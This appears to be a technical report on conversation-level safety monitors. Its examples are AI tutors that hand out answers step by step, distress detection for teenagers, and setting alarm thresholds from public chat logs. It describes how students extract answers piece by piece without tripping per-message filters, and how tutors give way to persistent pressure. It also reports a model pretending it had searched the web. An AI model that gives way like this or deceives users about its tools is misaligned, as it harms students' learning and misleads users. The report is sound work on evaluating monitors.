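| 2 | What do I do with the bracket? | Multiply everything inside it by 5. | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Can you show me? | 5x − 10 = 3x + 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | How do I get x on one side? | Subtract 3x: 2x − 10 = 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | What about the 10? | Add it to both sides: 2x = 18 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
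| 6 | And now? | Divide both sides by 2. | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

All six questions are reasonable. A filter for final answers finds none because the tutor never writes "x = 9", but the student has worked out only 18 ÷ 2.

D first rises at the fourth turn. If the monitor checks the tutor's draft before the student sees it, the tutor can hold back the second worked step and respond in one of these ways:

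1. It asks for an attempt: "What could you do to both sides so that x is only on the left?"
2. If the student doesn't know, it gives a hint: "Which term would you like to get rid of on the right?"
3. If the hint doesn't help, it asks about a simpler case, such as 4y = y + 6, and has the student apply the same idea to the original equation.
4. If this keeps happening over several problems, it tells the teacher.

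The first three responses take an honest student less than a minute, so the tutor can start them as soon as D rises above 0. The fourth needs a higher threshold, because a teacher with 150 students won't read an alert for every equation. A weekly summary is more useful, because if nine students in a class needed to be shown how to expand a bracket, the teacher can see that the topic needs to be taught again.

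The step list is easy to write for a linear equation. An essay has no fixed sequence of steps, so a teacher would have to decide which parts the student must do alone, such as choosing the argument.

### When a student is stuck

A rising help level can also be a sign of good teaching. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes how expert human tutors begin with indirect cues and become more direct when a student is stuck, often by working through an example.

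Suppose the student had suggested "5x − 2" and then "5x − 7" before asking to see the expansion. The tutor could give the same reply, but the student would have tried the step first, so E(t) would stay at 0. The monitor therefore has to read the student's messages as well as the tutor's.

A tutor that only ever asks questions isn't a good solution. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, had 131 adults complete three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered everything, one only asked questions, and the third, CoMeT, adjusted its help. For each decision in a task, CoMeT goes through these stages:

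1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
2. It asks again with a more specific hint.
3. It works through a similar, smaller problem and asks the learner to apply the idea.
4. It makes that one decision for the learner and moves on.

CoMeT returns to the first stage as soon as the learner uses the help. It counts requests for help and requests to write the program together, so a learner can't restart the sequence by asking differently, but someone who is really stuck still gets an answer.

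CoMeT revealed the full answer in about one session in 16, compared with one in six for the tutor that only asked questions. That tutor couldn't give partial help, so when a learner was about to quit or had been stuck for too long, it could only reveal the answer. Learners also found CoMeT less frustrating. The study did not test what they had learned, and children may react differently from the adult volunteers.

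Software also needs a rule for what counts as an attempt. A student who types "7? 8? 9?" is guessing, and students have long used guesses to get answers out of tutoring software. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which CoMeT reduced its help. The reduction tended to hold when the learner's message was about the decision at hand, even if it was short or wrong, so relevance is a better sign than length that a reduction will hold. But Hou and colleagues also counted "you decide" as relevant, so a monitor that looks for attempts needs a stricter rule.

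Ignoring a hint should not count against a student either. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, scored both sides of more than 9,000 tutoring chats. Students using real chatbots followed the tutor's guidance less than the students in benchmark conversations. Neagu and colleagues argue that this is often because the students have a different goal. For example, a student who has solved the equation may want to check one line and has no reason to answer questions about the rest.

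### Better practice scores, worse exam results

A tutor's slide into giving finished answers matters only if those answers leave students knowing less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether they do with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details.

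The experiment ran in autumn 2023 in about 50 classes from grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice part. The first group had only notes and textbooks. The second could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. The third had a guarded version of GPT-4, whose prompt contained the correct solution, common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without the full answer.

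| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded GPT-4 | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The scores for the GPT-4 groups are the first group's average plus the estimated effect of each tutor.)

The unrestricted tutor raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no measurable difference to exam scores. The guards therefore prevented the drop in exam scores, but students learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

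Copying explains the drop in exam scores better than wrong explanations do. Students' most common kind of message to the unrestricted tutor was a simple request for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked this tutor for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores on the affected problems but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they would likely have repeated the mistakes on the exam.

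Students didn't notice the effect. Those with the unrestricted tutor did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school therefore can't rely on student satisfaction to tell whether a tutor gives away too many answers.

The experiment has limits as evidence for a session-level monitor. The guarded tutor differed from the unrestricted one in two ways, the hints and the correct solutions in its prompt, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so their scores are weak evidence of what they remembered a month later. The unrestricted tutor usually gave the answer straight away. The experiment therefore shows that students who get answers without working for them learn less, but it doesn't test whether getting an answer in six small steps reduces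 learning as much as getting it all at once.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave students mathematics exercises and measured their learning on a later test. During the exercises, AI help after a mistake made students more likely to answer correctly on their next attempt. The most promising results on the later test came when students also had to work towards several correct answers in a row, but those gains were only marginally significant.

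### How long tutors hold out

A prompt that tells a tutor to give only hints tends to lose its effect when a student keeps asking. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, tested this with simulated students. They instructed an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to teach through questions. Each conversation ended after 16 turns, or earlier if the tutor abandoned its role, for example by revealing the answer or explaining too much.

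On mathematics problems, the tutor revealed the answer in 68% of conversations when the student kept demanding it, and in 61% when the student tried to extract it bit by bit, as in the algebra session. Emotional pressure and false claims to have understood worked in about a third of conversations.

The study also included several defences against repeated demands. One was an output filter that rejected bad replies and had the model write new ones. Another, the researchers' own method, retrains the model to keep its internal state close to its state when teaching well.

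| Defence | Conversations in which the tutor gave way | Average turn | Conversations with excessive refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 68% | 7.1 | 6% |
| Output filter | 45% | 6.6 | 10% |
| Retrained model | 32% | 9.4 | 2% |

The filter helped, but the tutor still gave in in almost half of the conversations and needlessly refused requests more often. Retraining worked better, but the tutor still failed in almost a third of conversations, and retraining requires access to the model's weights. Failures came at around the seventh turn on average, so a test of three or five turns would miss many of them. The exact rates probably don't apply to the larger models that most commercial tutors use.

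*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematics, physics and chemistry. It reports that "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations. These percentages seem to cover only one of the benchmark's 11 categories of harm, which includes excessive trust in the tutor, dependence and emotional attachment. Average harm over all the categories rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. The simulated students in the longer conversations were also written to push the tutor towards a failure step by step, so neither result estimates how often tutors fail with ordinary students.

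The benchmark shows why a tutor can fail by giving a correct answer. When a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, a good tutor has the student substitute 2 and see what happens, rather than replying that x is 5 and writing out the derivation.

### Distress spread over many messages

On Monday a student tells the tutor, "Sorry, I'm useless at this." On Thursday she mentions that she hasn't slept again, and the next week she writes that the test won't matter soon anyway. Each remark is common among teenagers, and dozens of messages about algebra separate them, but together they are a reason for an adult to talk to her.

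A direct mention of suicide or self-harm should trigger the per-message guardrail at once. The conversation-level monitor should track weaker signs. It should not average them over all messages, because messages about schoolwork would dilute them, and it should keep its count of them when the student opens a new chat.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues in *JMIR Mental Health*, argues that most safety tests miss risks that develop over long conversations. The tests usually score a reply after one turn or a few, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In April 2025, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The article also describes a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which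 GPT-5's responses about suicide and self-harm got worse as the conversation grew longer. A later version largely avoided this problem.

The article is an argument rather than an experiment, and it concerns general chatbots, which students use differently from a homework tutor. It also gives a reason to doubt monitors, which is that a transcript without signs of distress can't show that a student is safe. Two people can write similar words in very different states of mind, and psychiatrists know that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

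Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SaplingGuard*, describe a guardrail for teenagers that does use the conversation's history. It has three parts, all based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

1. The first keeps a profile of the user, with lasting traits such as age and family situation and passing ones such as mood.
2. The second compares the conversation and the profile with a list of 36 risks, including academic pressure, body image and family conflict. A risk that it finds at one turn stays on the list of risks to check at later turns.
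3. The third rewrites a risky message before the chatbot receives it and adds advice on how to respond. If it finds no risk, it leaves the message alone.

The test consists of 276 three-turn dialogues that begin harmlessly, introduce a risk and then ask the chatbot to endorse a harmful view. Averaged over nine chatbots, the share of harmful replies was:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | All turns |
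|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SaplingGuard | 9.7% | 19.8% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| With SaplingGuard | 6.2% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Without SaplingGuard, chatbots' replies get worse as the dialogue goes on, which supports using the conversation history. However, the test only measures whether the chatbot replies badly. SaplingGuard does not alert anyone, so a tutor can reply perfectly to a distressed student without any adult finding out.

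A school may not need the profile, which is the most intrusive part of the system. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the full system reduced harmful replies from 18.4% to 5.3%, compared with 6.6% without the profile. The profile mattered more at the third turn, where harmful replies were 3.9% with it and 7.6% without it. A school would have to weigh that gain against keeping notes on each child's family and moods, and to consider the legal questions separately.

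Replacing the third part with a fixed safety instruction cut the share of harmful replies further, to 4.5%, but made the replies blander. The share that both rejected the harmful idea and offered constructive help fell from 21.7% to 13.0%.

### What false alarms cost a school

All of SaplingGuard's test dialogues build towards a risk, and its main results include no false-alarm rate for harmless chats. A school needs that rate before it connects such a system to staff alerts.

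Suppose 1,000 students use a tutor, and in any week five of them need help from an adult. A monitor with an 80% detection rate finds four of the five. If it also flags 2% of the other 995 students, it raises about 20 false alerts, so only one alert in six is correct. Over a 38-week school year, it raises about 760 false alerts. If staff need half an hour for each one to read the messages, talk to the student and write a note, the false alerts take about 380 hours.

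False alarms harm students too. English homework often deals with grief and violence, and if a teacher takes a student out of class over an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, the student may stop writing honestly to the tutor or anyone else. Too many false alarms can also make staff slower to react to a real one.

The school can vary its response with the strength of the evidence, rather than raise the threshold and miss more students in real need. For weak signs, the tutor can show the name of someone at the school whom the student can talk to, which does little harm if the monitor is wrong. When signs accumulate, a trained staff member can read the flagged messages in context before anyone approaches the student. Explicit statements should go to the safeguarding lead immediately.

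The tutor should not respond by ending the chat. Morrin and colleagues compare abrupt refusals to a therapist walking out. They cite evidence that people often improve during contact with a crisis line and that sudden disconnections can interrupt the improvement. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule does harm.

### What the English standards require

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, cover both problems. The online safety charity SWGfL describes the 2025 version as non-statutory.

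- **Filtering:** Products should keep up their filtering standards for the whole of a conversation and moderate content with an understanding of its context. A filter that judges each message without the earlier ones would struggle to meet the second requirement.
- **Alerts:** Products should alert local supervisors to harmful content and to anything a student discloses that suggests a safeguarding issue. The supplier has to confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before the product goes live, and high-risk alerts must reach that person within an agreed time.
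- **Distress:** Products should detect signs such as negative language, sudden increases in requests for help, use at night and repeated refusals to end a session. Responses should come in tiers, from links to support pages up to a safeguarding flag, and should always direct the student to human help.
- **Over-reliance:** Products should start with hints or partial steps, ask students for input, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". They should also report to teachers how often students hand their thinking over to the system.

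The algebra session shows a gap in the last of these. The Department for Education gives examples of students handing over their thinking, such as clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting in an answer or choosing "complete this for me". The student did none of these, so a product that counted only such actions would report no over-reliance, even though the tutor had done three of the four steps.

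The standards don't define a genuine attempt or set any detection or false-alarm rates. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for illustrated examples of what the standards mean in practice, for a resource the university is developing with the department.

One requirement is that products enforce time limits that students can't bypass, and block further use until a member of staff resets them. If a student reaches the limit while describing something serious, the tutor would cut the conversation off. The product can stop the tutoring at that point but keep the support contacts on the screen and alert the safeguarding lead.

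### What a tutor would need to show

A supplier should test a tutor in conversations of at least 16 turns to show that it doesn't gradually start giving answers. Some simulated students should demand the answer and others should ask for one step at a time. The test also needs pairs of conversations with the same requests, in which only one student makes attempts. A good tutor gives that student more help. The supplier should also report how often the tutor withholds help from students who are stuck.

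The supplier should then compare students' results on an exam taken without the tutor, at least several weeks later, with those of classes that used only a textbook. Practice scores can't replace this exam because they rose with both tutors in the Turkish experiment.

For distress, the supplier should report the detection rate and the number of false alerts per 1,000 students per week. The test conversations should spread weak signs of distress over several sessions and include harmless material that sounds alarming, such as essays about war. Clinicians should help write these conversations, because a language model may portray distressed teenagers as far more explicit than they really are.

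A school trial can then measure how soon a person reads each alert and whether the student accepts support. It should cover evenings and weekends, when students do much of their homework and the safeguarding lead may not be at work.

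## Setting the alarm threshold from public chat logs

A company needs an alarm threshold before it launches an assistant, when it has no conversations of its own to base one on. Even after launch, employees' and students' conversations are private, so the monitor's builders may never read them. Many builders therefore use public chat logs, which are published collections of real conversations between people and chatbots.

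These logs suit one half of the task. As Mishra and colleagues point out, harmful sessions are rare and often unlabelled, while harmless ones are plentiful, and a limit on false alarms requires only harmless ones. The recipe they recommend for production has three steps:

1. Choose a budget, meaning the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept, such as 1%.
2. Score 1,000 harmless sessions from ShareGPT and pick a threshold that keeps false alarms within the budget.
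3. Apply that threshold to the CRA-Bench test sessions and read off the detection rate.

Setting the threshold by its false alarm rate is more practical than setting it to catch 90% of harmful sessions, as in the other tests. A company knows how many alerts its reviewers can read, but it seldom has enough harmful sessions to measure detection.

### A margin of 0.016

Mishra and colleagues applied the recipe to two networks trained on all five families of CRA-Bench. One of them, CRA-Net DA, had extra adversarial training.

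| Network | Basis for the threshold | Threshold | False alarms on ShareGPT | Reported detection on CRA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 90% detection | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| CRA-Net DA | 90% detection | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| CRA-Net | 1% budget | 0.774 | 1% or less | 64% |
| CRA-Net DA | 1% budget | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

Mishra and colleagues present the seemingly ideal last row as their main result for deployment, but the two thresholds for CRA-Net DA are only 0.016 apart. The network flags every ShareGPT session at the lower threshold and none at the higher one, so all 1,000 sessions must score between 0.476 and 0.492.

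If a company's harmless sessions scored just 0.016 higher than the ShareGPT ones, the monitor would flag all of them. A chatbot that writes longer answers than those on ShareGPT may get different scores, for example, because reply length is one of CRA-Net's inputs. Mishra and colleagues don't report how much such differences affect the score.

Retraining moves the threshold much further. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net DA on three families of paraphrased sessions, the threshold for 90% detection was 0.697, and the network flagged none of the ShareGPT sessions. When they used five families and a weaker adversarial penalty, the threshold was 0.476, and the network flagged all of them. An operator therefore has to set the threshold again after every retraining.

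The threshold search also needs checking, because Mishra and colleagues report the same thresholds for a 5% false-alarm budget as for a 1% budget. On 1,000 sessions, 5% allows 50 false alarms and 1% allows 10, so the looser budget should normally permit a lower threshold. Either dozens of sessions have tied scores or the search stopped too early. This matters for plain CRA-Net, which misses 36% of the harmful sessions at a threshold of 0.774 and might catch more at a lower one. An operator can avoid stopping too early by sorting the scores and taking the lowest threshold that fits the budget.

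### Detection can't rise with the threshold

According to the table, CRA-Net DA catches 90% of the harmful sessions at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492. Both figures can't be right for the same test set, because any session that scores above 0.492 also scores above 0.476.

The 90% may be the target that Mishra and colleagues set on their validation sessions rather than a result from the test sessions, but that would not explain the 100%. If the network caught 90% of the harmful validation sessions at a threshold of 0.476, it caught at most 90% of them at 0.492. The test set has about 200 harmful sessions from the same generator. If the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of catching all 200 would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The two rows may come from different training runs, but either way, an operator should rerun the test before relying on the 100%.

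The two rates in the last row were also measured on different sources, one on real chats and the other on template-based attacks, so a network can separate the chats from the attacks by style alone. The harmless twins in CRA-Bench are a harder test, and CRA-Net DA flagged 17.5% of them on the three-family paraphrased set. Mishra and colleagues don't report how many twins the 0.492 threshold flags.

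In an office, most false alarms about the contractor would come from colleagues with ordinary reasons to ask where she sits. ShareGPT chats about holidays or spreadsheet formulas don't test for these false alarms. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate separately on public chats and on colleagues' ordinary questions, then set the threshold so that the higher rate stays within the budget.

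### What zero in 1,000 means

Mishra and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on the same sessions they used to set the threshold. Any threshold above the highest of the 1,000 scores gives a false-alarm rate of zero on those sessions, however good or bad the monitor is.

The chance that a new session from the same source scores higher than all 1,000 earlier ones is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The true rate of false alarms could be higher if the sample happened to contain unusually low scores. By the same calculation as for NEXUS's 25 harmless sessions, no alarms in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. For a company with 100,000 sessions a day, that is up to about 300 false alerts a day. If 100 of those sessions are harmful and the monitor catches them all, as few as one alert in four would be correct.

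A threshold set to meet a false-alarm budget must also allow for chance variation in the sample. If an operator wants to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate on new chats is below 1%, the threshold should flag at most 4 of the 1,000 sampled sessions, rather than 10. The operator can check the rate directly on a second sample that wasn't used to set the threshold.

These calculations assume that new sessions resemble the sample, but Mishra and colleagues dropped sessions that contained unsafe keywords and kept only those with 2 to 16 user messages. The keyword filter keeps harmful chats out of the sample, which should contain only harmless ones. But it may also remove harmless sessions, such as a nurse asking about an overdose or a security trainer requesting a phishing example. These sessions are among the most likely to cause false alarms, so the filter probably makes the measured false-alarm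 rate too low. It would be better to have a person read the sessions with unsafe keywords and put the harmless ones back.

### Moving a threshold to other data

The threshold for the weighted sum of signals is the clearest example of one that fails on new data. A threshold of 0.018 separated the two groups in CoSafe almost perfectly, but in that dataset a session's length showed which group it belonged to. When Mishra and colleagues applied the same threshold to 120 harmless ShareGPT sessions, it flagged all of them.

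The published results for CRA-Bench thresholds on 1,000 ShareGPT sessions contradict each other. The text gives CRA-Net DA a false-alarm rate of 0% with the threshold from the original sessions, while the table gives 60%. For plain CRA-Net, the text gives 11.6% and the table 0%.

The weighted sum has no false alarms in this test, but that doesn't show it works well. Its listed thresholds, 0.994 and 0.643, are the same as CRA-Net's, so they may not be its own. No CoSafe session scored above 0.688 on the weighted sum, so an alarm set at 0.994 would have missed all of those attacks.

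Mishra and colleagues also reused a threshold from CRA-Bench in their outside test. CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.919 on that test, but at the reused threshold it caught only 20.7% of the 750 CoSafe attacks (about 155) and flagged 1.8% of the 222 three-turn ShareGPT chats (4).

Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose attacks score 0.8 and harmless chats 0.4 in the training data, and an operator sets the threshold at 0.6. If new attacks score 0.5 and new harmless chats 0.2, every attack still scores higher than every harmless chat, but the monitor catches none of the attacks. A lower threshold would have caught 90% of the CoSafe attacks instead of one in five, but it would also have flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats.

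The 1.8% is also much lower than the rates on the larger ShareGPT sample, where thresholds set the same way on paraphrased sessions flagged 20% of chats when three training families were used and 80% when five were used. Session length could explain part of the gap. A session's score is the highest score of any turn, so a chat with 16 turns has more chances to cross the threshold than a chat with three. The sample used to set a threshold should therefore have about the same mix of session lengths as the traffic the company expects.

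### How the three logs came about

Mishra and colleagues used ShareGPT, but a builder could also choose WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran the same OpenAI moderation tool on all three datasets and reported the figures below in the *WildChat* paper.

| | ShareGPT | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Chats that ChatGPT users chose to share | Free chatbots built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | A website for trying out and comparing 25 models |
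| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Average number of turns | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Turns in English | 92% | 53% | 78% |
| User messages flagged as unsafe | 0.16% | 6.05% | 3.08% |

The share of flagged messages is almost 40 times higher in WildChat than in ShareGPT, so a threshold that meets a 1% budget on one log may miss it by a wide margin on the other. People also choose which chats to share on ShareGPT, so it probably contains few about sensitive workplace matters such as a colleague's sick leave.

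Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to the two chatbots on Hugging Face. Users needed no account but had to accept and then confirm a data-sharing agreement before starting. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 61.9% concerned creative writing or help with it, and 6.7% concerned coding. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual.

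*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations collected over five months in 2023 from a site where visitors could talk to one model, choose two to compare, or chat with two anonymous ones side by side. Almost half of the conversations are with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open model that the site offered by default. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. People using an office assistant mostly want to get work done, so their sessions would probably begin differently.

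Most WildChat conversations are too short to test a session-level monitor. About 59% have a single turn, so they have no history to score, and 3.7% have more than ten turns. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 37 of these longer conversations.

A disclosure threshold set on these logs would be too low for some workplaces because personal data has been removed from the logs. Zhao and colleagues used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained identifying information. Both steps remove the details that a disclosure record counts, so harmless sessions will score lower on these logs than similar sessions in an office where the assistant routinely gives out names and extensions. In that office, the threshold would raise too many false alarms.

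The logs also differ in what they record about users. WildChat includes a scrambled (hashed) IP address, the user's country and state, and some browser details, so researchers can link conversations that probably come from the same person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat rather than LMSYS-Chat-1M partly for this reason. Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW* that the LMSYS release has no user identifier. Without one, a builder can't ensure that the samples used to set and check the threshold contain different users, or test a monitor that has to follow a student over several weeks.

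Two samples called "WildChat" can also have different contents. Kireyev explains that the public release of a later version, WildChat-4.8M, leaves out content that moderation flagged, while a restricted-access version keeps it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from 478,498 English conversations and removed those that the chatbot refused at once and those tagged as adversarial or explicit. These filters make sense for a study of ordinary use, but a threshold set on the filtered data would miss many of the sessions most likely to raise a false alarm. Builders should report the exact version and filters along with the threshold.

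### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with private conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot for the general public. Their Copilot data included a random sample of 175,061 conversations from April to September 2024. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose of each conversation. The table shows each purpose's share of conversations at the start and end of the period studied for each product. The WildChat period began earlier.

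| Purpose | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact | 62.4% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 16.6% |
| Gather information for a task | 12.7% → 19.2% | 22.7% → 11.3% |
| Generate or edit text | 6.1% → 11.6% | 22.8% → 55.3% |
| Reach a website | 5.3% → 1.7% | Almost none |

By the end of the period studied, more than half of WildChat's conversations asked the chatbot to write text, compared with about one in nine on Copilot. Drafting a story may involve many long revisions, while looking up a fact may take only one short answer. Session length and reply length affect a monitor such as CRA-Net, so the same threshold could give very different false-alarm rates on the two products.

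WildChat also overrepresents heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson measured how much the mix of purposes differed between groups of users, on a scale where 0 means identical. WildChat as a whole differed from Copilot's least active users by 0.34 and from its most active users by 0.26. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing was the subject of 21.6% of conversations on WildChat, compared with 3.5% on Copilot.

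A few heavy users can dominate a sample of public chat logs. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of over 500,000 English WildChat conversations involved fiction, much of it from very active users. One of them revised the same story about a time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations. A monitor that records personal disclosures may mistake the jobs, homes and secrets of invented characters for those of real people. Role-play can also look like an attempt to get the model to play a character without safety rules. A threshold set on WildChat may therefore be too strict or too lenient for a company assistant, depending on the signal.

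Many conversations in the newer release, WildChat-4.8M, weren't typed by a person chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson defined a template as the same first 500 characters in at least 100 conversations, and found that templates account for 39% of the dataset. The most common one sets up a playful character for a gaming group's chat and appears 200,698 times. Another has the model write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, a topic that *WildVis* (2024) also found to be distinctive of WildChat. Most of the common templates appeared in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only earlier conversations for their main comparison. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which scripts had probably submitted.

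Templates make a sample look bigger than it is. If 390 of 1,000 sessions come from a few templates, they add little information about other users. If the monitor raises no false alarms in the other 610, that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.5%, rather than the 0.3% limit you would get by counting all 1,000. Builders can reduce this problem by keeping one session per template and only a few per user.

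Bing Copilot is a product for the public, so its traffic isn't a good model for a company assistant either. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations, and reports a broad mix of writing, technical work, communication and summarising. WildChat's many writing and coding requests may be closer to that mix than Copilot's factual questions are. But the study used private account records from more than 1,500 organisations, and a builder can't set a threshold from its published totals.

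### Few harmful sessions to find

Public logs might also contain real attacks, which would let a builder measure both rates on conversations from the same source. Mishra and colleagues tried this with WildChat, searching 200,000 English conversations for ones whose moderation scores rose over time. They found 59 and matched them with 59 harmless conversations.

That is about one conversation in 3,400. At the same rate, the 478,498 English conversations in the original release would contain about 141 attacks. If a monitor caught 80% of 59 attacks, the margin of error on that 80% would be about 10 percentage points either way.

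The results also couldn't be used to set a threshold. CRA-Net, trained on CoSafe, had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, but its threshold came out at 1.0, the top of the scale, so Mishra and colleagues consider the error rates unreliable. Counting turns gave an AUROC of 0.68, so the two groups still differed in length. The weighted sum did worse, at 0.59. Mishra and colleagues don't treat the test as evidence that their monitor works on real attacks.

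The 59 conversations don't show how common accumulated risk is, because a search based on moderation scores finds only conversations whose messages look increasingly harmful. It would miss the contractor session, in which every question looks ordinary. To find sessions like hers in a public log, someone would have to read for combinations of facts, and most of the names that connect those facts are missing from WildChat.

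### The best case for public logs

Testing on public logs is a good way to find thresholds that are badly wrong. The threshold of 0.018 seemed excellent on CoSafe but flagged all 120 ShareGPT chats, and the same kind of test caught the networks that flagged 80% or 100%. A builder can run this test in an afternoon, before any employee has used the assistant. A monitor that flags most holiday plans and cover letters isn't ready for an office, whatever the office's own traffic looks like.

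The strongest evidence that old public chats are informative about current traffic comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to predict how often a new model will misbehave. They took real conversations up to one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they repeated the check on real traffic and compared the rates.

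One study estimated how often models misbehave, usually starting from recent ChatGPT conversations. To test whether outsiders could make such estimates, the study also used 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate of a misbehaviour is 10 in 100,000 replies, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or 4, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 18 or 6.

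Predictions from WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is respectable, given that the conversations were two or three years old and began with much weaker models. It suggests that public logs can help a builder compare two options, though not with great confidence.

Even with the better data, a average error can hide large misses on individual behaviors. Williams and colleagues used recent ChatGPT conversations to predict that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than to changes in what users asked. WildChat conversations start with even less information about tools.

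The comparison covers only part of what people do with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic through OpenAI's programming interface (API), coding sessions in Codex, temporary chats, employees' own chats and conversations with attached files. Company assistants and agents mostly fall into these excluded categories. Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that the WildChat logs predict OpenAI's traffic better than other companies', because WildChat users were talking to OpenAI models.

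The study predicts how often a model misbehaves, not how often a monitor raises a false alarm. Its check also covers only the final reply, while a session-level monitor scores the whole conversation. If a false-alarm estimate were also off by a factor of 2.44, a budgeted rate of 1% could become 2.44%, or 2,440 false alerts in 100,000 harmless sessions instead of 1,000. A company might tolerate that for a week. But the study doesn't show that the error would stay within that factor, and for CRA-Net DA, a shift of 0.016 in the score is enough to go from no false alarms to an alarm on every session.

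Builders can still borrow part of the method. The replies in public logs come from 2023 and 2024 models, and a monitor uses those replies to count refusals and disclosures. Having the company's own model write new replies to the same user messages would make the test more realistic. This works well for the final reply, but if an earlier reply is replaced, the user's next message may no longer fit because it responds to the old one. A new reply can also change whether the user would have continued. For about half of the models with precise estimates, Kireyev estimates that a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message.

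### Which conclusions survive in each setting

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured false alarms on logs from document assistants, agents or classroom tutors. In each of these settings, the monitor's most useful signals depend on information that no public chat log contains.

| Setting | What public logs lack | What they can still show | What they can't set |
|---|---|---|---|
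| General chatbot | Current users and the current model | Whether a threshold is far too low, and roughly which of two monitors raises fewer false alarms | The exact false-alarm rate |
| Company assistant that searches documents | Retrieved passages, sensitivity labels, access rights and the names of real colleagues | Whether ordinary writing and coding requests trigger the monitor | The threshold for facts disclosed about one person |
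| Agent with tools | Tool calls and their results, permissions and destinations | Whether the user's side of the chat triggers the monitor | Any threshold for a sequence of actions |
| Classroom tutor | The student's age, the assignment, the teacher's limits on help and a record over several weeks | Whether stories about grief or violence trigger the distress monitor | The limit on help, or the number of distress alerts per student |

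## Checking the monitor on live traffic

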